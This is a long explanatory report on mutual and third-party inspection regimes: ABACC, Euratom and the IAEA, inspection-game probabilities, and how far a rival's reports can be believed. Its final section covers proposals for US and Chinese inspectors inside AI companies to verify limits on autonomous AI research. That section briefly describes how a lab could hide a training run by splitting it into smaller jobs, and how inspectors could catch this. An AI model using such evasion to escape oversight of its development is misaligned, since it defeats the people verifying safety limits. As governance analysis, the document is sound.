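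Argentina and Brazil also resented pressure from the United States and other nuclear suppliers. They wanted to keep developing their own technology without joining a treaty they considered unfair. Inspecting each other helped them resist that pressure together, whereas the superpowers had no comparable outside party to satisfy.

ABACC is therefore good evidence that two states with sensitive industries can run a technically competent joint inspectorate for decades, but weak evidence that such an agency would survive hostility between them. As far as is publicly known, no ABACC inspection has found a diversion of nuclear material, so the agency has never had to tell one government that the other was cheating. Nobody knows whether its commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians could agree on such a finding.

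### Can other rivals copy ABACC?

The two ABACC directors Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about whether the system could work in other regions. Orpet Peixoto, from Brazil, thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno, from Argentina, was more doubtful, because trust in South America had grown among engineers before it reached political leaders. Both thought ABACC had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections.

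Dunlap doubts the model would work between Israel and Iran or between the two Koreas, where one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not. India and Pakistan are more evenly matched, and Dunlap thinks they might manage the technical side, though they may not want regular inspections. An agency for two nuclear powers would also have a harder job than ABACC, because it would have to work around weapons and weapon materials that both sides kept secret. The information barriers of the Trilateral Initiative were meant to solve this problem.

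*Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a paper from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, proposes ABACC as a precedent for cooperation on lithium and other minerals, but it too is cautious. It attributes the agency's survival to symmetrical inspections, long-serving technical staff, insulation from the foreign ministries and a shared vital interest in avoiding an arms race. The insulation is only partial, since foreign ministry officials sit on ABACC's commission, and the shared interest matters more. CEBRI points out that in minerals the two countries mostly compete for profits, so they would first have to build a common interest.

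Leading AI powers may have both kinds of interest, since they compete for profits and military advantage but could also share a fear of losing control of the technology. That fear may or may not be strong enough to support a joint agency ("Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions"). Two states could still use some of ABACC's methods without first creating an agency. They could adopt common accounting rules, train inspectors together or send samples to each other's laboratories, much as Argentine and Brazilian engineers had begun to do before 1991.

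## Euratom and the IAEA: two inspectorates for the same plants

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded by a 1957 treaty, sends inspectors to civil nuclear plants throughout the European Union. Its members inspected only each other for nearly twenty years, whereas Argentina and Brazil accepted the IAEA's inspectors almost from the start, under the Quadripartite Agreement. Euratom's members accepted IAEA inspection after a long dispute, mainly with the Soviet Union, over whether a group of allies can vouch for its own members.

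### Inspectors with legal powers

Euratom's inspectors are officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and do not answer to any national government. The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out their powers.

A German company that runs a reactor fuel factory must declare the factory's basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records from which the Commission can account for the uranium. The Commission must consult the German government before an inspector's first visit to Germany, but not before that inspector's later visits. The inspector can go anywhere at any time, see any data and question anyone who handles nuclear material, as far as the checks require. German officials can come along as long as they do not delay the work.

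If the company turns the inspector away, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and get the court's approval afterwards. The German authorities then have to make sure the inspector gets in. A company that breaks the rules risks a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, or the loss of its nuclear material.

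A Euratom inspector who meets a refusal can turn to a judge, but inspectors under the missile treaties could not. When Soviet officials at Votkinsk refused the X-ray, the American commander could only protest. The judge has authority over Euratom's member states only because they had already accepted a common court, which rival states would find hard to do.

The treaty also leaves a large gap. The Commission checks only that material isn't diverted from the use its owner has declared, whether or not that use is peaceful. Material for defense is exempt once it is being specially processed for that purpose or has been placed in a military establishment. France could therefore build nuclear weapons without breaking Euratom's rules.

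### Former enemies who had become allies

In 1957, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that created Euratom. German troops had occupied all or part of the other five countries during the Second World War, which had ended 12 years earlier, but by 1957 all six belonged to NATO.

Euratom was therefore mainly a system of inspection among allies, though some of them had reason to watch West Germany closely. Soviet diplomats later took some comfort from this, because they thought France, Belgium and the Netherlands also did not want a German bomb and would take an interest in what West Germany's plants were doing.

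Euratom's treatment of inspectors' nationality also suggests an arrangement among allies. The INF Treaty and ABACC assign inspectors by nationality, but the safeguards chapter of the Euratom treaty has no such rule. Under that chapter, the Commission could send a German official to a German plant and never send a French one, so each member has to trust the Commission as an institution. To its members, Euratom was close to a neutral auditor, but the Soviet Union saw it as NATO inspecting itself.

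### "Inspection by allies"

The complaint about self-inspection is as old as Euratom. In 1958, the United States agreed to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel and to leave the inspections to Euratom itself. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the new IAEA, fought this arrangement because he expected other regions to demand the same and set up their own agencies, such as a "Latinatom". He lost, largely because the Eisenhower administration wanted to encourage European unity.

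The dispute returned during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American draft, in August 1965, called for safeguards by the IAEA or "equivalent" international safeguards, which in practice meant Euratom's. According to a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the Soviet Union rejected Euratom's checks in 1966 as merely inspection by allies. Its main worry was West Germany. Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to admit IAEA inspectors if West Germany did the same, and East Germany made a similar offer on the further condition that it could join the IAEA.

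One could share the Soviet objection without thinking Euratom's inspectors incompetent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he did not doubt Euratom's safeguards, but that the problem was how to convince some 120 other countries, some of which might also want to form small groups and inspect themselves. The Soviet Union was inconsistent, since it refused inspections of its own civil plants, as Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, points out in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*.

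Euratom's members had their own objections to the IAEA. Some of its inspectors might be Soviet citizens, and France worried about industrial espionage by East Europeans. West Germany and others complained of discrimination because France, as a recognized nuclear power, would not have to admit IAEA inspectors. This would give France's nuclear industry an advantage over those of its five partners. They also feared that such a split could break up Euratom.

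Bunn mentions that West Germany and Italy had a less respectable motive for resisting IAEA inspection, since they were not sure they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. Belgium and the Netherlands, which supported the treaty, seemed willing to accept some inspections beyond Euratom's. Because some members had other reasons to keep the IAEA out, the members' defense of Euratom is weaker evidence of mutual trust than it first appears. Still, none of them seems to have wanted the IAEA there as protection against another member.

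The United States tried to answer these objections. It pointed out that a host could reject individual IAEA inspectors, and it asked Britain to join it in voluntarily opening civil plants to the IAEA. That way, France's five partners would not be the only advanced industrial countries with IAEA inspectors in their factories.

### Bookkeepers and outside accountants

In March 1967, the United States proposed that the IAEA verify Euratom's system rather than replace it. If the two agencies could not agree on how within three years, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply. Euratom's members rejected this provision, which the negotiators called the "guillotine" clause. The United States then accepted a German version that set a three-year target for agreement but no penalty for missing it. According to ACDA, the Soviet negotiator flatly rejected this version. Moscow would not accept Euratom safeguards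 in the treaty even if the IAEA verified them.

ACDA's deputy director had meanwhile suggested that the two inspectorates could work like a company's bookkeepers and its outside accountants. Euratom would keep the books, and the IAEA would check its work from time to time. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded at first.

Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states." This allowed Euratom's members to negotiate with the IAEA as a group without the treaty having to mention Euratom. Bunn and Timerbaev had discussed the problem on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Neither had permission to change his government's position, so the Americans reported the draft to Washington as a Soviet proposal, and the Soviet delegates reported it to Moscow as an American one.

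In October 1967, the American ambassador to Euratom recommended the draft to one of its commissioners because it would let the non-nuclear members negotiate collectively (Schaetzel, 1967, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The United States and the Soviet Union presented an agreed text on January 18, 1968. Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the treaty but delayed ratification until they had negotiated IAEA rules they could accept. Bunn notes that this delay gave them considerable leverage.

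Euratom had a court, penalties and nearly unlimited access to civil plants, but the Soviet Union still would not rely on it. More inspectors or better instruments would not have helped, because the Soviets objected to who employed the inspectors. An AI agreement could have the same problem. China would have little reason to trust American allies' inspections of each other's data centers, and states outside a joint American and Chinese inspectorate might not believe its findings either (see "Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions").

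### The agreement of 1973

Seven non-nuclear members, Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in Brussels on April 5, 1973. Specialists usually call it INFCIRC/193, the document number of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). It took effect on February 21, 1977, according to the Council of the EU, and now has 26 member states as parties, every EU member except France. These include Poland, Czechia and Hungary, so East Europeans, whom France once feared as IAEA inspectors, can now work for Euratom.

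Under Article 3, the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system. It must take account of how effective that system is, so it can do less where Euratom works well. It must still make independent measurements and observations, and can't simply adopt Euratom's conclusions.

The German fuel factory reports to Euratom, which checks the figures, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes in the stock. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA how many items its inspectors will check and what they contain, so that the IAEA can decide on statistical grounds whether to attend. Both agencies normally take samples from the same randomly chosen batches. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers if IAEA inspectors were present, and an inspection report if they were not.

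IAEA inspectors are supposed to watch Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough for their purpose. They can do more if an unforeseen problem makes it essential and urgent. They may also measure the material themselves, obtain duplicate samples and bring their own instruments. But on routine visits they can go only to points the two agencies have agreed on in advance. They normally give this factory a week's notice, though they may make some visits unannounced.

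The agreement also caps the IAEA's routine work at each plant. At the factory, the IAEA can spend 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram" of uranium, which is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If the factory processes 500 tonnes a year, enriched to 4 percent, that is 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms, and the cap is 420 inspector-days. The cap for a power reactor is 50. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 times the square root of the plutonium's weight in kilograms, so 900 kilograms would allow 900 inspector-days. The IAEA can therefore spend most of its time at plants whose material is close to what a bomb needs.

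The actual number of days can be lower, depending partly on how well Euratom performs. The criteria include how independent its checks are from the companies that run the plants, how promptly it reports, and whether its reports match the IAEA's own measurements.

Other rules deal with the members' fear of espionage. The IAEA must state the name, qualifications and nationality of each proposed inspector, and Euratom can object. West Germany and its partners could therefore keep out Soviet inspectors, but repeated refusals that obstructed inspections would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Euratom can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and have the IAEA read them there.

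Most disputes can go to a tribunal of five arbitrators. Euratom and its member states choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and these four elect the chair. But Euratom cannot take the most important finding to arbitration. The IAEA's board can conclude that the agency is unable to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, and can report this to the UN Security Council without proving a diversion. The superpowers' treaty commissions had no comparable power.

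### From observation to partnership

At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched while Euratom's inspectors did the work. At others, including those making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel, the two agencies formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes how much work this duplicated. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and Euratom presumably took at least as many for its own laboratories, although about half the total would have been enough. The agencies were even developing separate video systems. Both writers were IAEA officials, but Euratom's side was just as critical. *How Euratom evaluates five years New Partnership Approach IAEA* cites a 1991 joint review which found that the IAEA was doing far more in Euratom countries than elsewhere.

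On April 28, 1992, IAEA Director General Hans Blix and Euratom's commissioner, António Cardoso e Cunha, agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person," so two inspectors would no longer do or watch the same task. The agencies would also share laboratories, develop equipment together and replace some visits with cameras and automatic instruments.

Under the new arrangement, inspectors fully checked the nuclear material at an ordinary power reactor once a year and made three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, with extra visits when spent fuel left the site. A single inspector from either agency could make a quarterly visit, so Euratom's inspector might install or remove a camera that the IAEA also relied on. The camera sat in a sealed unit, and a separate device recorded where it was installed. Officials from both agencies reviewed the pictures together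 in Luxembourg, but each agency drew its own conclusion.

Blix told the IAEA's board that member states would accept a real partnership but not a delegation of the IAEA's tasks. There is little difference between the two when a Euratom inspector visits a reactor alone. The IAEA's conclusion is then independent only if its seals, location records and checks on the Euratom inspector's work are good enough to reveal a false result. ABACC and the IAEA depend on their shared cameras in the same way.

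The savings were large. The figures in Thorstensen and Chitumbo cover the IAEA's inspectors only:

| IAEA inspector-days a year | Around 1990 | Under the new approach |
|---|---|---|
| All non-nuclear Euratom members | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First plutonium-uranium fuel factory | about 650 | 330 |
| Second plutonium-uranium fuel factory | about 410 | 290 |

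Better cooperation explains only part of the decline, because two large facilities had also shut down and the first plutonium-uranium factory was not fully operating. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 inspector-days saved. The IAEA used some of the saved time for inspections in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

Figures for recent years measure different things, so they do not continue this series. Euratom carried out some 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, using about 1,000 inspector-days, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities worldwide in 2024.

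A Euratom regulation that took effect on July 6, 2025, reduces paperwork for users of small amounts of nuclear material and requires some builders to plan for safeguards when they design a complex plant, according to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025).

### Britain leaves Euratom

Britain's departure separated the two inspectorates' work. Until the end of 2020, Euratom's checks covered more than 100 British sites and other holders of nuclear material. Its inspectors were at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in northwest England, about three weeks out of four. They visited enrichment plants every month and some small users only once in several years. The IAEA could choose any site on Britain's list of civil facilities but inspected far fewer, including plutonium stores at Sellafield and the enrichment plant at Capenhurst. Euratom passed Britain's accounting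 reports to the IAEA.

Britain therefore had to build its own system of accounting and inspection. In the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), it promised the EU that this system would match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage. Britain gave the job to its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). When it took over, ONR (2020) said it had trained or hired inspectors and accountants and set up a computer system for the reports. Its safeguards team grew from six people to 26, according to ONR (2022).

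Britain also needed a new agreement with the IAEA, because the old one had included Euratom as a third party. The two sides signed it in June 2018. The IAEA kept its right to inspect British civil sites, and ONR took on the duty of helping its inspectors. The British government has since proposed removing leftover rules from the transition and bringing its regulations closer to the IAEA's (*Nuclear safeguards regulations 2019 2021 changes government response*).

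ONR could replace Euratom's accounting and visits, but not its independence from Britain. The UK government had described verification by international inspectorates, independent of the country, as a fundamental principle. ONR is a British agency that inspects British plants, which is self-inspection in a stricter sense than Euratom's inspections were. Sites that the IAEA does not choose presumably no longer have regular foreign inspectors.

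Other governments could accept Britain's departure from Euratom more easily because Britain already has nuclear weapons, and nobody depended on Euratom to find out whether it would build them. The Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require Britain to have IAEA safeguards. If Germany left Euratom, its neighbors would lose the inspectors they share with it and would depend much more on the IAEA.

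The governments left no gap in the IAEA's rights, even for Britain. According to the Council of the EU, the IAEA's new agreement with Britain took effect at 23:00 on December 31, 2020, the same hour that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over from Euratom.

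## How far an opponent's inspection report can be believed

The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom's inspectors because of who employed them, and any report by an interested party raises the same doubt. How much such a report should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation and how truthfully their government reports what they found.

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have used models called inspection games to study the chances of finding a violation. In these models, an inspector with a limited number of visits plays against a host that may want to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats them as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, in which a tester can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) explains that they differ from quality control because a cheating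 host plans its violation around the inspectors, whereas nobody in a light-bulb factory is trying to hide the faulty bulbs.

### The chance of finding a violation

Inspectors can protect themselves by choosing sites at random. If every site is equally likely to receive a visit, the host gains nothing by hiding a violation at one site rather than another. Suppose the host has N sites, k of them in violation, and the inspectors visit n different sites. The chance that they find at least one violating site is

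1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that miss every violating site. For a host with 100 sites, and the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed, the formula gives these results:

| Violating sites out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one with 18 inspections | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
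|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 90 |
| 5 | 64% | 37 |
| 10 | 88% | 20 |

If the single violating site stays in violation for five years and the inspectors draw a new sample every year, their chance of finding it rises from 18 to 63 percent.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every violation at the sites they visit. If they overlook half, the chance of detecting a single violating site in the first year falls to 9 percent. If that site is missing from the host's list, the chance is zero.

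Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that a host can also tamper with the pool from which the inspectors choose. If the host added 100 innocent sites to its list and the quota stayed at 18, the chance of finding at least one of five violating sites would drop from 64 to 38 percent.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to expose it. At a 64 percent chance of discovery, cheating would leave the host worse off on average if the harm from discovery were a little more than half the benefit of success. At 18 percent, the harm would have to be more than four and a half times the benefit.

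### A host that counts the visits

Inspectors also have to decide when to use their visits, and the host can count how many they have left. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) explains Dresher's model of this problem. Suppose the inspectors have one visit to use over two months, the host will cheat at most once, and a visit in the same month always exposes the violation. If the inspectors always visit in the same one of the two months, the host cheats in the other.

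Suppose also that being caught would hurt the host as much as success would help it. The inspectors should then visit in the first month with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. A host that cheats in the first month succeeds two times out of three and is caught the other time, so its average gain is one third of what a success is worth. A host that waits can cheat safely only if the visit is already over, which happens one time in three, so its average gain is the same.

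For n months and m visits, the host's average gain is C(n−1, m) divided by the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). Over 12 months, one visit leaves the host an average gain of 85 percent of the value of a success, six visits leave 18 percent and ten leave 0.3 percent. These figures are more favorable than those for 100 sites because each visit in this model covers everything the host has.

Inspectors do even better if they announce the odds of a visit in advance and keep to them, but choose the dates at random. Von Stengel shows that the host then acts legally as long as any visits remain. Under a treaty with a fixed yearly quota, nothing restrains the host from the last visit until the next quota begins.

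### Clean reports and accusations

A rival has strong reasons to look for violations and publicize them, so when it reports none, outsiders can conclude that there was probably nothing to find. But it might also accuse an innocent host in order to embarrass it or justify its own arms program, so its accusations are weaker evidence than its clean reports.

A rival's clean report can be much more believable than its accusation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hosts are violating an agreement, and a rival reports 90 percent of violations but also accuses 20 percent of innocent hosts. It accuses 90 guilty hosts and 180 innocent ones, so an accusation should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 33 percent. It gives clean reports on 10 guilty hosts and 720 innocent ones, so a clean report should lower the estimate to 1.4 percent.

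A neutral auditor is more cautious than a rival inspector. Given 100 guilty hosts and 900 innocent ones, it accuses 60 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent, which makes 60 correct accusations and 18 false ones. An outsider should therefore be 77 percent confident in an accusation. But the auditor also clears 40 guilty hosts along with 882 innocent ones, so a host with a clean report still has a 4.3 percent chance of being in violation.

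The results change with the assumed rates:

| Who reports | Violations reported | Innocent hosts accused | Chance of a violation after an accusation | Chance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Neutral auditor | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4.3% |
| Rival that is careful about accusing | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1.1% |
| Rival with reasons to keep quiet | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
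| Rival that is careful and keeps quiet | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

The rival's accusation becomes better evidence than the auditor's if the rival accuses fewer than 3 percent of innocent hosts. Its clean report becomes worse evidence than the auditor's if the rival reports fewer than about 67 percent of violations or the auditor reports more than about 88 percent. A rival's clean report is therefore better evidence only if the rival looks harder than the auditor or hides less of what it finds.

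Outsiders who were more suspicious to begin with will believe both accusers more, but they will still believe the auditor more than the rival. If they start out 50 percent sure of a violation, they should be 82 percent sure after the rival's accusation and 97 percent sure after the auditor's. The real rates are unknown, and there have been too few proven violations under the missile treaties and ABACC to estimate them.

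Even a rival eager to report violations can't report those its inspectors never see. If a government that has found nothing invents accusations equally often against guilty and innocent hosts, the value of its clean report depends only on its chance of finding a real violation. With 18 inspections of 100 sites, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 8.4 percent if cheating would involve one site, 3.9 percent if five, and 1.4 percent if ten. A clean report from any inspector is therefore weak evidence against a small violation, and the low figure in the illustration applies to large-scale cheating.

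Observers who expect to miss violations may still suspect a state when they find no evidence against it. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They knew that Iraq was skilled at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

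### What a government knows and what it can prove

Only the inspecting government knows whether its inspectors really found anything. Suppose they detect 90 percent of violations and mistake an innocent host for a guilty one 1 percent of the time. After a discovery, their own government can be 91 percent sure of a violation. A third government that hears the accusation can be only 33 percent sure, because it must allow for deliberate lies.

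Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, did not think this gap ruled out mutual inspection. He argued that inspection usually serves mainly to reassure the principal parties, who will decide for themselves how to respond to a violation. Each party would trust its own staff more than an international agency's, receive the information directly and be better able to judge its quality. The parties would also avoid arguments about an agency's budget, staff and voting rules.

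A government that wants outside support has to show some of its evidence, but doing so can do harm. Coe and Vaynman call this the disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence may reveal how the government obtained it, which would help the violator hide better next time. It may also weaken other states' reasons to comply, for instance by showing that cheating is common. The United States faced the first problem when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile.

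Outsiders are in a similar position with the unconfirmed charge that China has secretly tested nuclear weapons, which Rombach and Wirth discuss in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion imitated the kind of muffled test China is alleged to conduct. Better detection may make the United States surer of its own judgment, but other governments would still need to see the data or take their own measurements.

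Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was also pressing for reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites. Such visits would give each government evidence it could trust more than the other's assurances, but third states would still have to rely on what the two chose to tell them.

Two practices can make a rival's inspection report easier for outsiders to believe. Finkelstein suggested that an inspecting state could invite other countries to join its teams or show its findings to selected governments. The second practice is signing the reports, as under the missile treaties. If the host's escort has signed a count of launchers, outsiders who see the report don't have to rely on the inspecting state's word for that number, though they still have to judge for themselves whether it amounts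 to a breach.

### Silence and collusion

A government may find a violation and keep quiet because it wants a trade deal, needs the host's help in another dispute or hopes to save the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. NIPP publishes arguments against arms control, so its view of Washington's motives is not neutral. But if NIPP is right, an American accusation is stronger evidence of a violation than the illustration suggests, and American silence is weaker evidence of compliance.

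Public silence from both parties is also ambiguous when inspection reports are confidential, as they were under New START. The inspectors might have found nothing, or the parties might have been discussing a problem in private.

Collusion is worse for outsiders because it affects both sides' reports at once. If there is more than about a 28 percent chance that the two rivals in the illustration have agreed never to accuse each other, the rival's clean report is worth less than the auditor's. The real threshold is probably lower, because two states are more likely to make such a pact if they have violations to hide. Having both states report doesn't help, so outsiders need a checker who is not part of the pact ("Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions").

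### Equal rights as a restraint

Fear of retaliation helped keep INF inspections fair, and it can also discourage a state from inventing accusations, since the other side can respond with invented accusations of its own.

This works better the longer both sides expect the arrangement to last. Suppose access to the other side's sites is worth one unit a year, and abusing the rules once gains three units but leads the other side to end access for good. If the agreement has a 90 percent chance of surviving each further year, future access is worth nine units (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on), so a state would lose more than it gained by abusing the rules. If the yearly chance falls to 70 percent, future access is worth only about 2.3 units, and the state would gain more than it lost. The restraint therefore weakens when the parties need it most, as a treaty nears its end or political relations get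 worse.

The other side must also be able to detect the abuse. It will notice a locked gate right away, but it may never learn that an inspector memorized a floor plan for a military planner.

Fear of retaliation reduces false accusations, but it can suppress true ones too. A government with a few minor breaches of its own may choose not to report the other side's. The last row of the table shows the combined effect. A rival that makes few false accusations but reports only half of all violations gives outsiders slightly worse evidence than the neutral auditor, both when it accuses and when it doesn't. In that case, fear of retaliation has removed the main advantage of using an opponent as inspector, which is its eagerness to find fault.

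### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because checking a host conflicts with protecting its secrets. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can monitor it and respond with force or by arming itself. They found similar results when both states could arm and monitor each other.

An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming a bad bet, and it must not teach the inspecting side so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. A simplified form of the condition for the first requirement, without the discount for future gains, is

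[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the host would lose if the other side learned it was cheating. G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapon than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying to build the weapon.

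Suppose, in invented units, that λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitoring must then reveal at least a third of secret programs. If the weapon is more decisive and G is 80, it must reveal at least two thirds. Suppose also that any monitoring able to reveal more than half would show the inspecting side how to win a war. An agreement on the less decisive weapon is then possible if monitoring reveals between a third and a half of secret programs, but no level of monitoring works for the more decisive one.

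Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The host could open its sites until the chance of discovery was high enough to deter cheating, and the inspecting side would not need to promise good behavior.

The arms negotiations between the two world wars fit this argument. France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain feared that inspectors would expose weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in Iraq and in the Cold War, and estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

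These accounts rely partly on what officials said about espionage, however, and officials may have had other motives for saying it. Finkelstein suspected that governments sometimes argued about inspection because they were unwilling to bargain over the weapons themselves. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that leadership changes and domestic unrest can also matter, by creating enough uncertainty for adversaries to try an agreement. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk and demand intensive verification.

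### When one side has more to hide

Even with equal inspection rights, one state may reveal far more than the other. Coe and Vaynman compare an open state, where the press is free and civilian companies own the relevant sites, to a closed one, where the government controls the news and the military owns the sites. Inspectors would learn little extra in the open state, but in the closed one they might also discover how well other weapons work, how corrupt the government is or whether officers are loyal.

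If both sides must have the same inspection rights, the state with more to hide effectively sets the limit for both, because it will accept only as many visits as it can allow without exposing its secrets. It also has less to lose if inspections end, since it can learn much about an open rival from newspapers and company reports, so the threat of retaliation restrains it less.

An innocent state with many secrets may also look guilty, because it may refuse to open a suspected site. Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect its security secrets even when it had no active weapons programs. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a violation if the host has other reasons to keep inspectors out. Managed access, like the compromise at Resende, gives such a host another way to answer an accusation.

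Inspectors can report whether a state has kept to an agreement's limits, but even perfect inspection would not make those limits fair. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, warned that the Soviet Union might use some agreements to gain an advantage while keeping every promise in them.

Open societies have secrets too, many of them in private companies. Finkelstein thought mutual inspection suited agreements that involved few parties and did not require inspectors to look deeply into a country's affairs. If inspectors had to enter American electronics companies or question employees of the Atomic Energy Commission, he expected Congress and the public to prefer an international team to a communist one.

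## Proposals for American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. A common objection is that the United States could not tell whether China was slowing down too, because devices that check AI chips without exposing secrets might not withstand a determined government. Eight days after the message, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, answered in AI Frontiers that the two countries don't need such devices because they could place inspectors in each other's AI companies, which the researchers call whole-lab inspection.

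Proposals for whole-lab inspection cite missile inspections as a precedent, but they would give inspectors much more access. American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory could not go inside, and New START inspectors counted warheads that were kept covered. Whole-lab inspectors would read a company's internal messages and code.

### What the inspectors would see

Chinese inspectors at an American AI company could walk through its offices and data centers, examine the hardware and question employees. They could also read internal messages, worklogs, code repositories (shared stores of the company's programs and every change to them) and records of which chips were in use, when, and for whose job.

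This digital access is read-only, so the inspectors can't change code, start or stop a job, or operate the chips. Choussat and Khoja compare what the inspectors can see to what a company's head of security can see.

Much of this information already exists. AI companies keep logs of their experiments, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate work. A company could therefore give inspectors accounts on its existing systems instead of building new ones.

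The main strength of such wide access is that inspectors can check the records against each other. To hide a training run, the company would have to remove it from the job records, the chip records and the messages of everyone who worked on it. Those people would also have to lie to inspectors, so one honest employee could expose the run. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for many kinds of claims. But a Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret project would be giving information to a foreign government, so an agreement would have to protect such people from prosecution.

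The list of things inspectors could read does not include model weights. An agreement would have to exclude them explicitly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Inspectors could still use a hash to confirm which model the company was running.

### The limits they would check

The most important limit in the proposal concerns AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. Choussat and Khoja fear that such systems could design better successors, which could in turn design even better ones, faster than people could follow. Inspectors would examine the jobs that used the most computation to see whether they were meant to make models more capable. They would also check how long agents, AI programs that carry out many steps on their own, had worked without supervision. The proposal would bar agents from starting a training run or approving a model's release.

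Some of these rules are easy to check. If a named employee must approve every training run, inspectors can look for the approval in each job record, though they can't tell whether the employee thought about the decision.

Inspectors who looked only at the largest jobs could miss a run that was split into smaller ones. A run at the limit in the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations, takes about 7 million chip-hours, which a company could split into 1,400 jobs of 5,000 chip-hours each. But each job would have to load the weights that an earlier job had saved, so inspectors could link the jobs if they had access to the file records, though not if they only counted chips.

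Other limits would apply to post-training, which gives a model particular skills after its main training run. Inspectors could see from the training data which skills a company was working on, and compare test results from before and after post-training. Governments might allow training that makes a model harder to misuse or serves a narrow purpose such as medicine, as long as it does not make the model much more capable in general. The proposal also mentions data centers rebuilt so that they can run models but not carry out a main training run, and switches for shutting AI systems down quickly.

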